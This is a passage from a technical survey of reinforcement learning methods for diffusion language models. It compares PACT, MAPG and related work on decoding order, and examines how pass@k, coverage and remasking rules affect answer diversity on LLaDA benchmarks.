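The methods in the previous section judge a partial answer by grading a draft, by finishing it several times or by reading the model's confidence. PACT, which Singh and Belilovsky published in October 2026, instead trains a small network to judge partial answers. The network gives each partly masked text a score, called its potential, and PACT adjusts the probability of each decoding step to match the change in potential across that step. TraceRL also trains a value model to score partial answers, but it uses the scores only to compute advantages.

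### The reward-tilted target

PACT starts from a trade-off between earning rewards and staying close to the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. Let $r(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the reward for the finished answer $y$. The ideal policy $p^*$ maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If $p^*$ can be any distribution over decoding trajectories, the solution is

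$$p^{*}(\tau\mid q)=\frac{\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid q)}{Z_q}$$

where $Z_q$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reward-tilted target: the reference distribution, reweighted towards trajectories that earn high rewards. wd1 starts from a similar formula, but it applies the formula to finished answers and reweights the old policy instead of a frozen reference.

With PACT's default of $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 1 gives a trajectory $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight it would have with a reward of 0. If the reference model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the ideal policy solves it in 99.6%. If the reference model never solves the problem, the ideal policy doesn't either. The ideal policy also preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers with equal rewards.

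### From the target to a single step

The target describes whole trajectories, but the model chooses one step at a time. The potential connects the two. For a partly masked text $x$, it is

$$h(x)=\sum_{y}p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model finishes $x$ as the answer $y$. The potential is therefore the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's ways of finishing $x$. The potential of a finished answer is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and that of the fully masked answer is $Z_q$.

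Consider all trajectories that begin with the same steps and reach $x$. Adding up their probabilities under $p^*$ gives the reference probability of the shared steps, multiplied by $h(x)/Z_q$, because $h(x)$ already averages over every way to continue. One more step, from $x$ to $x'$, multiplies the reference probability by $P_{\text{ref}}(x'\mid x)$ and replaces $h(x)$ with $h(x')$. Dividing the second total by the first gives the ideal probability of the step:

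$$P^{*}(x'\mid x)=P_{\text{ref}}(x'\mid x)\,\frac{h(x')}{h(x)}$$

The derivation works because the decoder's next step depends only on the current text, not on how the decoder reached it. Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob $h$-transform.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. A step that leaves the potential unchanged should keep its probability under the reference model, while one that raises the log potential by 2 should become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Since no probability can exceed 1, only a step with a reference probability of about 0.135 or less can raise the log potential by 2.

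Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the reference model chooses between two tokens. It solves the problem 75% of the time after token A and never after token B.

| Text | Chance of success | Potential | Reference probability | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 25% | 2.60 | | |
| After token A | 75% | 5.79 | 0.33 | 0.33 × 5.79 / 2.60 = 0.74 |
| After token B | 0% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 × 1.00 / 2.60 = 0.26 |

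With PACT's smaller $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal probability of token A would be above 0.999.

### The loss

PACT learns an estimate $f(x)$ of the log potential. The estimate comes from the potential head, a two-layer network that reads the policy's internal representation of the answer, averaged over all positions. For a step from $x$ to $x'$ that commits tokens at the positions $S$, in a rollout that ends with the reward $r(y)$, the loss is

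$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\log\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}-\big[f(x')-f(x)\big]\Big)^2+\Big(f(x)-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(f(x')-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $p_i$ and $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token committed at position $i$.

The first square is the consistency loss. It is zero when the step's probability has changed by exactly the amount the potentials imply. The other two squares are the reward anchors, which pull the scores of both texts towards the scaled final reward. For a finished answer, PACT sets $f$ to $r(y)/\beta$ directly.

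Suppose the reference model gives a step a probability of 0.05, the policy gives it 0.10, and the potential head scores the text at 4 before the step and 6 after it. The log-ratio is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the gain in log potential is 2, so the squared difference is about 1.7. To match the gain, the policy would need to raise the step's probability to about 0.37. The consistency loss pushes the probability up and the estimated gain down until the log-ratio equals the gain.

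Training repeats four operations:

1. The policy answers 16 questions 8 times each, with 256 tokens, blocks of 32 and 128 decoding steps.
2. The program picks 16 steps from each rollout, spread over the trajectory up to the last token of the answer.
3. It runs the policy on the texts before and after each chosen step, and the reference model on the text before it.
4. It updates the policy and the potential head together to reduce the average loss.

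The policy differs from the reference model only in its LoRA weights, so switching these off recovers the reference model without keeping a second copy in memory. Decoding after training does not use the potential head.

The loss contains no estimate of the sequence likelihood and no clipped ratio. When all 8 answers to a question earn the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero, but this loss still gives some training signal. Singh and Belilovsky describe that signal as a correction for consistency that carries no information about which answers were better.

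### Departures from the ideal

The reward anchors do not estimate the true potential. That would require the reference model to finish each partial answer many times, or a correction for the difference between the two models. Rewards on an exponential scale would also be very noisy when $\beta$ is small. PACT therefore trains the head on $r(y)/\beta$ from a single rollout. The average of $r(y)/\beta$ is never larger than the logarithm of the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the difference can be large. These figures assume a reward of 0 or 1 and, for simplicity, the same chance of success for the policy and the reference model:

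| Chance of success from the partial answer | True log potential | Average scaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

A step that raises the chance of success from 25% to 75% should become 3 times as likely, because the true log potential rises by 1.1. If the head matched the anchors exactly, the rise would be 5, and the step would have to become about 148 times as likely. If a step reduces the chance from 25% to zero, its probability should fall by a factor of about 5,500 under the true potential, but by a factor of only about 12 under the anchors. The practical loss therefore overstates the value of progress and understates the harm of a mistake that makes success impossible.

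The head need not match the anchors exactly, since the consistency loss also affects it. A step with a reference probability of one third can become at most three times as likely, so the consistency loss and the head's error against the anchors cannot both reach zero there. Singh and Belilovsky describe the anchored score as a value function, an estimate of the current policy's expected reward. Matching each step's log-ratio to the change in such a value is an older reinforcement learning idea called path consistency.

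PACT's default loss also scores only the tokens drawn at each decoding step, not the positions. A full step draws the positions first and then the tokens, and the step-ratio identity holds for the two together. As in TraceRL, training can still change the decoding order indirectly.

### Results on LLaDA

Singh and Belilovsky trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct with LoRA, without a supervised stage. The table gives accuracy at 256 tokens, alongside the best other method in their comparison. DTM is a 2026 method that trains towards a similar reward-tilted target, but on partly masked texts that it constructs itself.

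| Benchmark | Before training | PACT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 89.1 | 86.1 (SPG) |
| MATH-500 | 32.4 | 44.4 | 42.2 (MAPG) |
| Countdown | 24.2 | 79.9 | 81.3 (DTM) |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 26.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 (DTM) |

PACT's gains over the untrained model are far larger than the sampling error, but some of its leads over other methods are not. Its 2.2-point lead on MATH-500 is about one standard error, and its 0.3-point lead on Sudoku amounts to at most one puzzle. On Countdown, it is behind DTM. Only its 3.0-point lead on GSM8K is clear, at about three standard errors of one score. That is a little over two standard errors of the difference between two independent scores, which has an error about 1.4 times as large.

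The gains held at 512 tokens, although the training rollouts were only 256 tokens long. PACT scored 89.0% on GSM8K, 45.8% on MATH-500, 80.7% on Countdown and 99.4% on Sudoku.

PACT averaged 78.2% over the four benchmarks at 256 tokens, 3.7 points ahead of DTM. The comparison does not include EGSPO-SA, whose scores in the previous section average 76.1%, 2.1 points below PACT. EGSPO-SA scored 85.2% on Countdown, higher than both PACT and DTM.

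These results fit the idea that step-by-step credit helps, but they do not isolate its effect. Singh and Belilovsky varied four settings and did not test PACT without the potential. They separately compared PACT with TraFL, which applies one balance condition to the whole answer, but the two methods also differ in how they estimate probabilities.

### Compute and sensitivity to settings

Singh and Belilovsky compared the resources needed to train with PACT and with AGRPO, the method from *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, which also updates individual decoding steps. They ran both on GSM8K for 900 batches of 128 rollouts, using 16 H100 GPUs.

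| | AGRPO | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Time per batch (seconds) | 37.5 | 41.3 |
| GPU-hours for 900 batches | 150 | 165 |
| GPU-hours to reach 85.1% | 53.4 | 28.6 |

PACT reached AGRPO's best accuracy, 85.1%, with about half the compute. At equal compute, PACT led by 2.6 points after 50 GPU-hours and by 5.1 after 150, so the result does not depend only on when PACT's noisy accuracy curve crossed 85.1%.

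The comparison is between two complete training recipes, which differ in more than the loss. AGRPO used its released settings, with 384-token rollouts, blocks of 12 and a random order of positions, whereas the test used 256 tokens, blocks of 32 and confidence-based decoding. PACT's training settings nearly matched the test's. PACT's learning rate on GSM8K was also four times AGRPO's. These differences may account for part of the saving.

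Using the released code, Singh and Belilovsky measured 42.2% for AGRPO on Countdown, but the current version of the AGRPO paper reports 79.7%, almost the same as PACT's score. They could not find the reason for the gap.

PACT needs only a few scored steps per rollout:

| Steps scored per rollout | GSM8K (%) | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88.4 | 32.8 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 41.1 |
| 32 | 88.6 | 58.3 |
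| 64 | 89.4 | 92.0 |

The times fit a fixed 24 seconds plus about one second per scored step. Scoring 64 steps instead of 8 nearly triples the time but changes accuracy by only 1.0 point, about one standard error. Singh and Belilovsky explain that all steps in a rollout share one final reward and much of their text, so scoring more of them adds little independent information. More rollouts would reduce the noise further.

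The value of $\beta$ matters more. Accuracy was 89.1% at both 0.05 and 0.1, but fell to 87.3% at 0.2 and 86.0% at 0.5. A larger $\beta$ makes the target less demanding and shrinks the gradient, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect too little training in the available time.

More surprisingly, following the test decoder's order within blocks of 32 during rollouts made no measurable difference to accuracy on GSM8K, even though every training text came from a rollout. PACT normally samples the order of positions at a temperature of 0.2, which stays close to confidence-based decoding. A temperature of 5 made the order nearly random and lowered the rollouts' rewards, but the trained model still scored 89.3% with confidence-based decoding. Across four temperatures from 0.05 to 5, accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.3%.

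### How far the tests reach

Singh and Belilovsky evaluated each model every 25 batches, up to 36 times in a full run, and reported its highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores somewhat. They did the same for the three methods they retrained, and several of the published scores were selected similarly. On MATH-500, where one standard error is 2.2 points, PACT's lead could be due to luck in the choice of checkpoint.

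They also trained a separate model for each task and tested it only on that task, so the experiments don't show whether training on GSM8K makes a model better or worse at programming or Countdown.

All the scores are for one greedy answer per problem, so they don't measure coverage. PACT may solve new problems, or it may only solve more reliably those that LLaDA could already solve in several attempts. The ideal target would preserve the variety of correct answers, but the practical loss departs from that target. Checking whether the variety survives would require pass@k at larger $k$.

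### MAPG: a gradient for the order

PACT's default loss leaves the choice of positions untrained. MAPG, or Mask-Aware Policy Gradients, which Raajesh and colleagues introduced in July 2026, trains it explicitly. At each step, the MAPG decoder predicts a token for every masked position and then draws the positions to commit, one after another. If $v_j$ is the log-probability of the predicted token at position $j$, the probability of drawing the positions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ in that sequence is

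$$P_{\text{order}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(v_{u_i}/\kappa)}{\sum_{j\in M_i}\exp(v_j/\kappa)}$$

where $M_i$ is the set of masked positions that the decoder has not yet drawn, and $\kappa$ is a temperature. This is known as a Plackett–Luce distribution. PACT's rollouts use the same kind of draw.

If the tokens at three masked positions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the default in MAPG, the weights are the squared probabilities, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The decoder draws the first position and then the second with a probability of 0.81/1.26 × 0.36/0.45, or about 0.51, whereas a greedy decoder would always commit these two.

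The gradient has one term for the order and another for the tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y)\sum_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{order}}(t)+\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{tokens}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

In practice, MAPG replaces the reward with an advantage relative to the other rollouts and clips the two terms separately. Both terms come from the same forward passes, so training the order adds almost no computation.

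Raajesh and colleagues prove that a gradient for the tokens alone can miss an improvement. In their example, an answer has two positions, and only the token at the first one affects the reward. Suppose the model gets that token right with probability 0.8 if it fills the first position before the second, and 0.4 otherwise. If it starts with the second position 70% of the time, its success rate is 52%. Lowering its confidence at the second position could reduce that share to 10% and raise the success rate to 76%. Because the token at the second position never affects the reward, only the order gradient trains the model to lower its confidence there. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they matter in real answers.

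The experiments compare MAPG with a version that lacks only the order term. Both use StepMerge, from the d2 method of Wang and colleagues, with 32 segments per trajectory, and score 12 of them. These are the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct at 256 tokens:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
| Tokens and order (MAPG) | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

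The order term raised scores by 2 to 4 points on all four benchmarks and at all three answer lengths. Any one of these gains could be partly noise, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance alone. MAPG's GSM8K accuracy also varied by no more than 0.2 points across three training runs.

The benefit grew when the decoder had more positions to choose from. When the whole answer was a single block instead of blocks of 32, MAPG's lead over the tokens-only version rose from 2.6 to 4.4 points on GSM8K and from 3.1 to 3.7 points on MATH-500. However, accuracy was much lower with a single block, at 63.1% on GSM8K even for MAPG.

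### LLaDOU: a separate module for the order

A year earlier, in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to choose the order in which it unmasks positions. Their method, DCoLT, adds a module to LLaDA that scores the masked positions, and samples which ones to unmask from a Plackett–Luce distribution over those scores. It rewards the whole trajectory when the final answer is correct, and trains the module together with the model. The resulting model, LLaDOU, reached 88.1% on GSM8K, 1.0 point below PACT.

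Huang and colleagues also trained the module alone, with LLaDA's weights frozen. They did not train the tokens alone, so it is unclear how much the module contributed to the final 88.1%.

A separate module has to learn from scratch which positions are good choices, whereas MAPG starts from the model's own confidence. In Raajesh and colleagues' GSM8K tests, DCoLT reached 84.3% at 256 tokens after about 800 GPU-hours, while MAPG reached 85.9% after about 160. DCoLT with merged steps processed batches almost as fast as MAPG but needed as many GPU-hours as full DCoLT and reached only 80.1%.

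### Why training the order did not help PACT

Singh and Belilovsky tried both designs. They added the policy-to-reference log-ratio of the order probabilities to the token log-ratio in the consistency loss.

| Order term in PACT | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1 |
| Through the model's own confidence | 87.7 |
| Through a separate head | 88.6 |

The 0.5-point drop with a separate head is well within the sampling error of about 0.9 points for one score. The 1.4-point drop is larger but comes from a single comparison on one benchmark. These results suggest that the order term did not help PACT, and they are only weak evidence that it does harm.

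The two methods use the order term differently, which may explain much of the conflict. MAPG multiplies both terms by the advantage, so the tokens of a correct answer receive their full update whatever happens to the order. In PACT, the sum of the two log-ratios has to match the gain in log potential. If the gain is 2, the policy can meet the target by making its choice of positions 7.4 times as likely and leaving the token probabilities unchanged, even if they needed correcting.

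Singh and Belilovsky offer a similar explanation for the shared version, which is that the model can change the confidence values that schedule its decoding instead of improving its answers. A separate head cannot change those values. But the decoder used in testing follows the model's confidence, so a decoding order that only the head has learned would not help then either.

PACT also started from a higher score. Without an order term, it scored 89.1% on GSM8K, while MAPG's tokens-only version scored 83.3% and had more room to improve. MAPG's order term also changes the token predictions, because it makes committed tokens in correct answers more probable relative to the tokens at positions left masked, so it may help for reasons unrelated to order.

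Experiments on frozen models suggest that the benefit of learning a decoding order depends on the number of decoding steps. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about 0.3 million parameters to choose which positions LLaDA-8B-Instruct decodes, using GRPO with the correctness of the final answer as the reward. It scored higher than every method they compared it with when LLaDA could run 4 to 32 times per answer on mathematics, or 8 to 16 times on programming. With 128 or 256 runs, one hand-designed rule did better on MATH-500, and several did better on HumanEval. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) likewise found that a learned order generally did best with fewer steps.

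Part of ReMaRL's advantage comes from masking committed tokens again so the model can make new predictions for them, which PACT, MAPG and LLaDOU cannot do. With 8 runs per answer, ReMaRL scored 50.0% on GSM8K, while a version without this ability scored 38.3%.

When the decoder takes many small steps, the model's confidence provides a good order for unmasking tokens. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, trained small networks to imitate a confidence-based decoder in fewer steps. To keep 98% of the accuracy of decoding one token at a time on GSM8K, a network given only the confidence values needed 52.9 runs of LLaDA per answer. Adding the model's internal representations reduced this to 42.1, but those representations worked poorly alone. At the highest accuracy targets on MATH-500 and HumanEval, simple untrained rules needed fewer runs than the learned network.

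PACT and MAPG both commit two tokens per step, so they run the model 128 times for a 256-token answer. A learned order has little to add in this setting, which agrees with PACT's result and makes MAPG's gain harder to attribute to order alone. However, MAPG's lead is larger with bigger blocks, which suggests that order does contribute. Decoding the MAPG model and its tokens-only counterpart in the same fixed order would help to separate the effects of order and token prediction. If MAPG kept its lead, the gain would have to come from better token predictions.

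## Does free decoding order narrow what a model can solve?

MAPG, LLaDOU and ReMaRL all try to give a diffusion model a better decoding order. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni and colleagues argue that in mathematics and programming, the freedom to choose an order narrows what a model can solve. Before reinforcement learning, the models they tested solved more problems under repeated sampling when decoding strictly from left to right. Ni and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning should collect its rollouts in that order too. Later work gives reasons to doubt two assumptions behind this argument: that the number of problems a model solves under repeated sampling before training is a good guide to what training can achieve, and that the free order is what reduces that number.

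### Coverage in free and left-to-right order

Ni and colleagues decoded the same untrained models in different orders. In free order, the decoder committed one token per step by confidence, within blocks of 32. In left-to-right order, it always filled the leftmost open position. Answers had 256 tokens, and the temperature was 0.6. These are the percentages of problems that LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved in 1 attempt and in 128:

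| Benchmark | Attempts | By confidence | Random order | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 78.6 | 43.3 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 128 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 30.4 | 14.1 | 27.9 |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| MBPP | 1 | 40.7 | 15.0 | 34.9 |
| MBPP | 128 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 40.5 | 12.4 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval | 128 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 83.0 |

Confidence-based decoding scored higher than left-to-right decoding on every benchmark with one attempt, but lower on every benchmark with 128. The reversal was largest in programming. On HumanEval, confidence-based decoding led by 6.0 points with one attempt and trailed by 15.9 with 128. Dream-7B and LLaDA 1.5, a version of LLaDA trained further on preference data, also gained less from extra attempts in free order than in left-to-right order.

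Ni and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem to check whether a model solves different problems in free order, even if it solves fewer. On HumanEval, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the 164 problems (about 35) only from left to right and 0.6% (one problem) only in free order. As they increased the block size there from one token, pass@8, pass@32 and pass@128 all fell.

Changing the sampling settings did not close the gap. Free order needed a higher temperature to reach its best coverage on HumanEval, which was still below the best coverage of left-to-right decoding. Ranking positions by entropy or by the margin between the two most likely tokens gave better coverage than the usual confidence rule, but still less than left-to-right order. Random order made single answers much worse because the model often had to fill a position before it had any useful context. Some of the resulting formulas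 had operators with nothing next to them.

The free order in these comparisons is mostly left to right. With confidence-based decoding, LLaDA-8B fills the leftmost open position in 73% of steps and Dream-7B in 92% (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, 2026). Further training on long worked solutions raised LLaDA's share to 81%. On Dream, then, the two orders differ at only about one step in twelve. Either those few steps have a large effect on coverage, or something other than the order reduces it.

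### Whether pass@k limits what training can reach

Ni and colleagues treat a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning as an upper bound on what that training can reach. The idea comes from research on autoregressive models, where Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without the training catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. According to Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Yue and colleagues took this to mean that training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

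Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two autoregressive models trained with GRPO and tested on 120 problems from AIME, the competition also used to test the TraDo models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before / after | Pass@256 before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2 / 25.1 | 69.1 / 68.3 |
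| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.3 / 19.8 | 61.6 / 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 19.8 / 28.3 | 68.3 / 66.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points and left coverage flat or slightly lower. The small drops are weak evidence that training reduced coverage. On Omni-MATH, average coverage fell by 0.8 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was 0.7.

A stable average can hide losses on particular problems. Zhou found that coverage fell by 39 points on problems that the untrained model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. It is unclear how many problems this figure is based on, because the paper lists 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall.

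This happens because training seldom samples rare solutions. If a model solves a problem with probability $w$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no correct answer with probability $(1-w)^G$. For $w=1\%$ and $G=8$, this is 92%, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems make the model's usual answers more likely, and the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

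These results support pass@k as a rough guide but not as a bound, since a model can finish training with a higher pass@256 than it started with. Zhou tried a variant of GRPO that first samples eight answers to each problem from the untrained model. If none is correct, training only holds the model close to its original predictions on that problem. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, 3.9 points above the untrained model, and pass@1 reached 29.0%. Zhou attributes this to the variant preserving rare solutions rather than discovering new ones.

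An experiment that mixed two models supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues let the untrained Qwen3-4B write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. The mixture nearly matched the trained model's accuracy, with a pass@1 of 19.0%. It solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the untrained one. The lead over the untrained model is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The mixture also has to run both models at every token. Still, training had taught the model useful choices whose benefit did not appear in its own coverage.

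Strictly speaking, the bound rules nothing out, because at a positive temperature every token has some probability and any answer will turn up eventually. Training depends on how often a correct answer appears in a group of 8 or 16 rollouts. A problem that the model solves once in 1,024 attempts yields a correct rollout in only 1.6% of groups of 16. The split on HumanEval at $k=1024$ therefore includes many solutions that would rarely appear in training. The difference between the two orders grows with $k$, so it is smaller at $k=8$ or $k=16$.

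### Lucky guesses at large k

When $k$ is large, a model can also score well by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested an autoregressive model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the untrained model solved every problem. Picking one of 30 equally likely values at random would give a pass@64 of 89% and a pass@128 of 99%.

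Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the model's answers are correct. Cover@0.2, for example, counts only problems that the model solves at least one time in five. Pass@k is a weighted average of this quantity over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At $k=1$, all success-rate thresholds have equal weight. At $k=128$, half of the weight falls on thresholds below about 0.5%, so problems the model almost never solves contribute nearly as much as those it solves reliably.

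Whether training appears to help can depend on the measure. On a harder set of probability problems, unlike those used in training, the untrained model had the highest pass@k at large $k$. Its coverage dropped sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least 2.5% of the model's answers were correct. Averaged over five such tasks, GRPO raised the share of problems with at least 20% correct answers (Cover@0.2) from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share with at least 80% correct answers (Cover@0.8) from 1.1% to 12.0%. Training therefore widened the range of problems that the model could solve with some reliability. Other research that Dragoi and colleagues cite finds that training can raise or lower pass@k at large $k$, depending on the subject.

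Guessing explains little of the difference between decoding orders. The difference is largest on HumanEval and MBPP, where an answer is a program that has to pass tests and can't be picked from a short list. Guessing is a more plausible explanation in mathematics, where the left-to-right lead at 128 attempts is only 2.0 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH-500. Slightly more varied final numbers might produce leads of that size.

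### Words that the decoder postpones

Ni and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to a few words that set the direction of an argument. On MATH-500, the words that LLaDA most often skipped and filled in later included "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". A left-to-right model has to choose such a word before generating what follows, so different attempts can branch in different directions. In free order, the decoder first fills in easier tokens further along. By the time it returns to the gap, only one connective may fit the later text.

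They measured the entropy of these words at the moment the decoder committed them. It was much lower in free-order decoding than in left-to-right decoding, although average entropy over all tokens was about the same. They call this effect entropy degradation.

Lower entropy at one word does not by itself mean less variety in whole answers. In the earlier example of "New York" and "Mexico City", the first word has an entropy of 0.69 nats if the model writes it first, and 0.50 if the second word is already there. In the latter case, the second word had an entropy of 0.69 when the model wrote it, so the total is 1.19 in either order. If the model's predictions are coherent and the decoder samples from them faithfully, postponing "Therefore" would likewise only shift the decision to the sentence after it. Real models are only roughly coherent, but a large loss of variety still suggests that the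 decoder is not sampling faithfully.

Preferring confident positions could be one cause. Suppose a decoder only ever commits a token at positions where the likeliest token has a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, prove that the entropy of an answer of $L$ tokens is then at most

$$L\left[-\delta\ln\delta-(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)+\delta\ln(|V|-1)\right]$$

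where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.74 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely tokens each time. This limit holds only for a decoder with a strict threshold. The usual decoder takes the most confident position available, however uncertain it is, so it sometimes has to commit tokens that a strict threshold would exclude.

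### Sampling a token before or after choosing the position

The name "confidence-based decoding" covers two different rules, as Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*. When the decoder commits one token per step, they work as follows:

- **Low-confidence remasking** samples a token at every masked position, commits the sampled token that has the highest probability, and throws the others away.
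- **Top-probability position selection** finds the position whose likeliest token has the highest probability, samples a token there, and commits it whatever it is.

At temperature 0, the rules are identical because the sampled token is always the most likely one. Nie and colleagues describe LLaDA's decoder for this case. At positive temperatures, the rules can behave very differently. The decoder that Ni and colleagues tested used low-confidence remasking.

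Suppose two positions are open. The first has "so" with a probability of 0.7 and "but" with 0.3, and the second has two tokens with 0.6 and 0.4. Top-probability selection fills the first position, writing "but" 30% of the time. Low-confidence remasking never writes "but" at this step, because either token it could sample at the second position has a probability higher than 0.3 and would be kept instead.

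More open positions make the filter harsher. Jeon and colleagues work through a toy model with 128 masked positions. At each one, the top token has a probability of 0.1 and 19 others share the remaining 0.9. Top-probability selection commits a token other than the top one with probability 0.9. Low-confidence remasking does so only if all 128 positions happen to sample such a token, because a single top token anywhere would win. The probability is

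$$0.9^{128}\approx 0.0000014$$

or about 0.00014%. The competition eases as positions fill up, and on average 7% of the finished answer consists of tokens other than the top one, most of them from the last steps. Raising the temperature barely helps. Even at an infinite temperature, where all 20 tokens are equally likely to be sampled, the share is 15% instead of 95%.

Every position in the toy model has the same predictions, and no token affects the others. Real text is different, so Jeon and colleagues measured the effect in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K question at a temperature of 1.2 and counted how often the committed token was not the model's first choice for its position.

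| Answer length and block size | Low-confidence remasking | Top-probability selection |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, one block | 0.7% | 37.6% |
| 256 tokens, blocks of 32 | 1.1% | 36.2% |

With remasking, the model often sampled tokens with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, but most of the tokens it committed had a probability above 0.9. It committed less likely tokens mainly when only two or three positions in a block were still unfilled. Answers still varied because random sampling changed which position was filled at each step, and this gave later predictions a different context. Pairs of answers whose decoding orders differed more also differed more in their text, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.96. Over repeated attempts, the model therefore explores many orders but chooses tokens almost greedily in each.

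Replacing the selection rule with top-probability selection recovered most of the lost coverage. On LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, it reached about the same pass@k as left-to-right decoding on all four benchmarks, for up to 64 attempts at a temperature of 0.6. Top-probability selection still fills confident positions first and can still postpone words such as "Therefore", so postponement cannot be the main reason for the gap in these tests.

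It may be a smaller one. The entropy and margin rules that Ni and colleagues tried both choose a position before sampling, according to a classification by Fang and colleagues, and neither quite caught up with left-to-right order. Fang and colleagues also compared the rules on another diffusion model, WeDLM-8B, using the same number of attempts for each:

| Rule | Token sampled | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
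|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Before choosing the position | 85.1 | 90.5 | 83.4 |
| Entropy | After | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| Margin | After | 83.8 | 90.3 | 76.5 |

Choosing the position first helped with the entropy rule but not with the margin rule, which also gave much worse single answers. So how a decoder ranks positions also matters.

### Adding randomness to the order

*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sampled tokens and their probabilities but chooses the next position to decode at random. In the basic version, the chance of choosing a position is proportional to the probability of the token sampled there. On LLaDA and Dream, this brought pass@k close to that of left-to-right decoding on four benchmarks, except for Dream on HumanEval.

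They explain the improvement by distinguishing "fork" tokens, where different solutions diverge, from "anchor" tokens, which show which solution was taken. A decoder that always takes the most confident position reveals the anchors first, while a random choice sometimes reaches the fork before them. This supports the idea that postponement matters. But the random choice also weakens the filter. In the two-position example, when the model samples "but", it now wins at least a third of the time, whereas before it always lost. The experiment does not show which of these two effects explains the improvement.

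The method was less effective on SDAR and LLaDA-2-mini, where left-to-right decoding still did better. Both began as autoregressive models and had much less diffusion training than LLaDA, about 50 billion tokens for SDAR and 200 billion for LLaDA-2-mini. Olausson and colleagues suspect that such models perform poorly when decoding in unusual orders. Random decoding caught up with confidence-based decoding on LLaDA after 64 attempts but stayed far behind on SDAR. Left-to-right order may therefore keep an advantage on models converted from autoregressive ones, whatever the sampling rule.

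### Starting at the most uncertain position

If something other than free order reduces coverage, a decoder might use free order to increase coverage. Jeon and colleagues tested this with Entropy-Guided Initialization (EGI), which changes only the first decoding step. The decoder samples its first token at the position with the highest entropy, using a temperature of 0.9, then continues with top-probability selection at a temperature of 0.6.

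This single change raised pass@k above left-to-right decoding, most clearly on GSM8K and HumanEval. Jeon and colleagues also looked at only the problems that the model gets wrong when it decodes greedily. The table gives the average pass@k on these problems:
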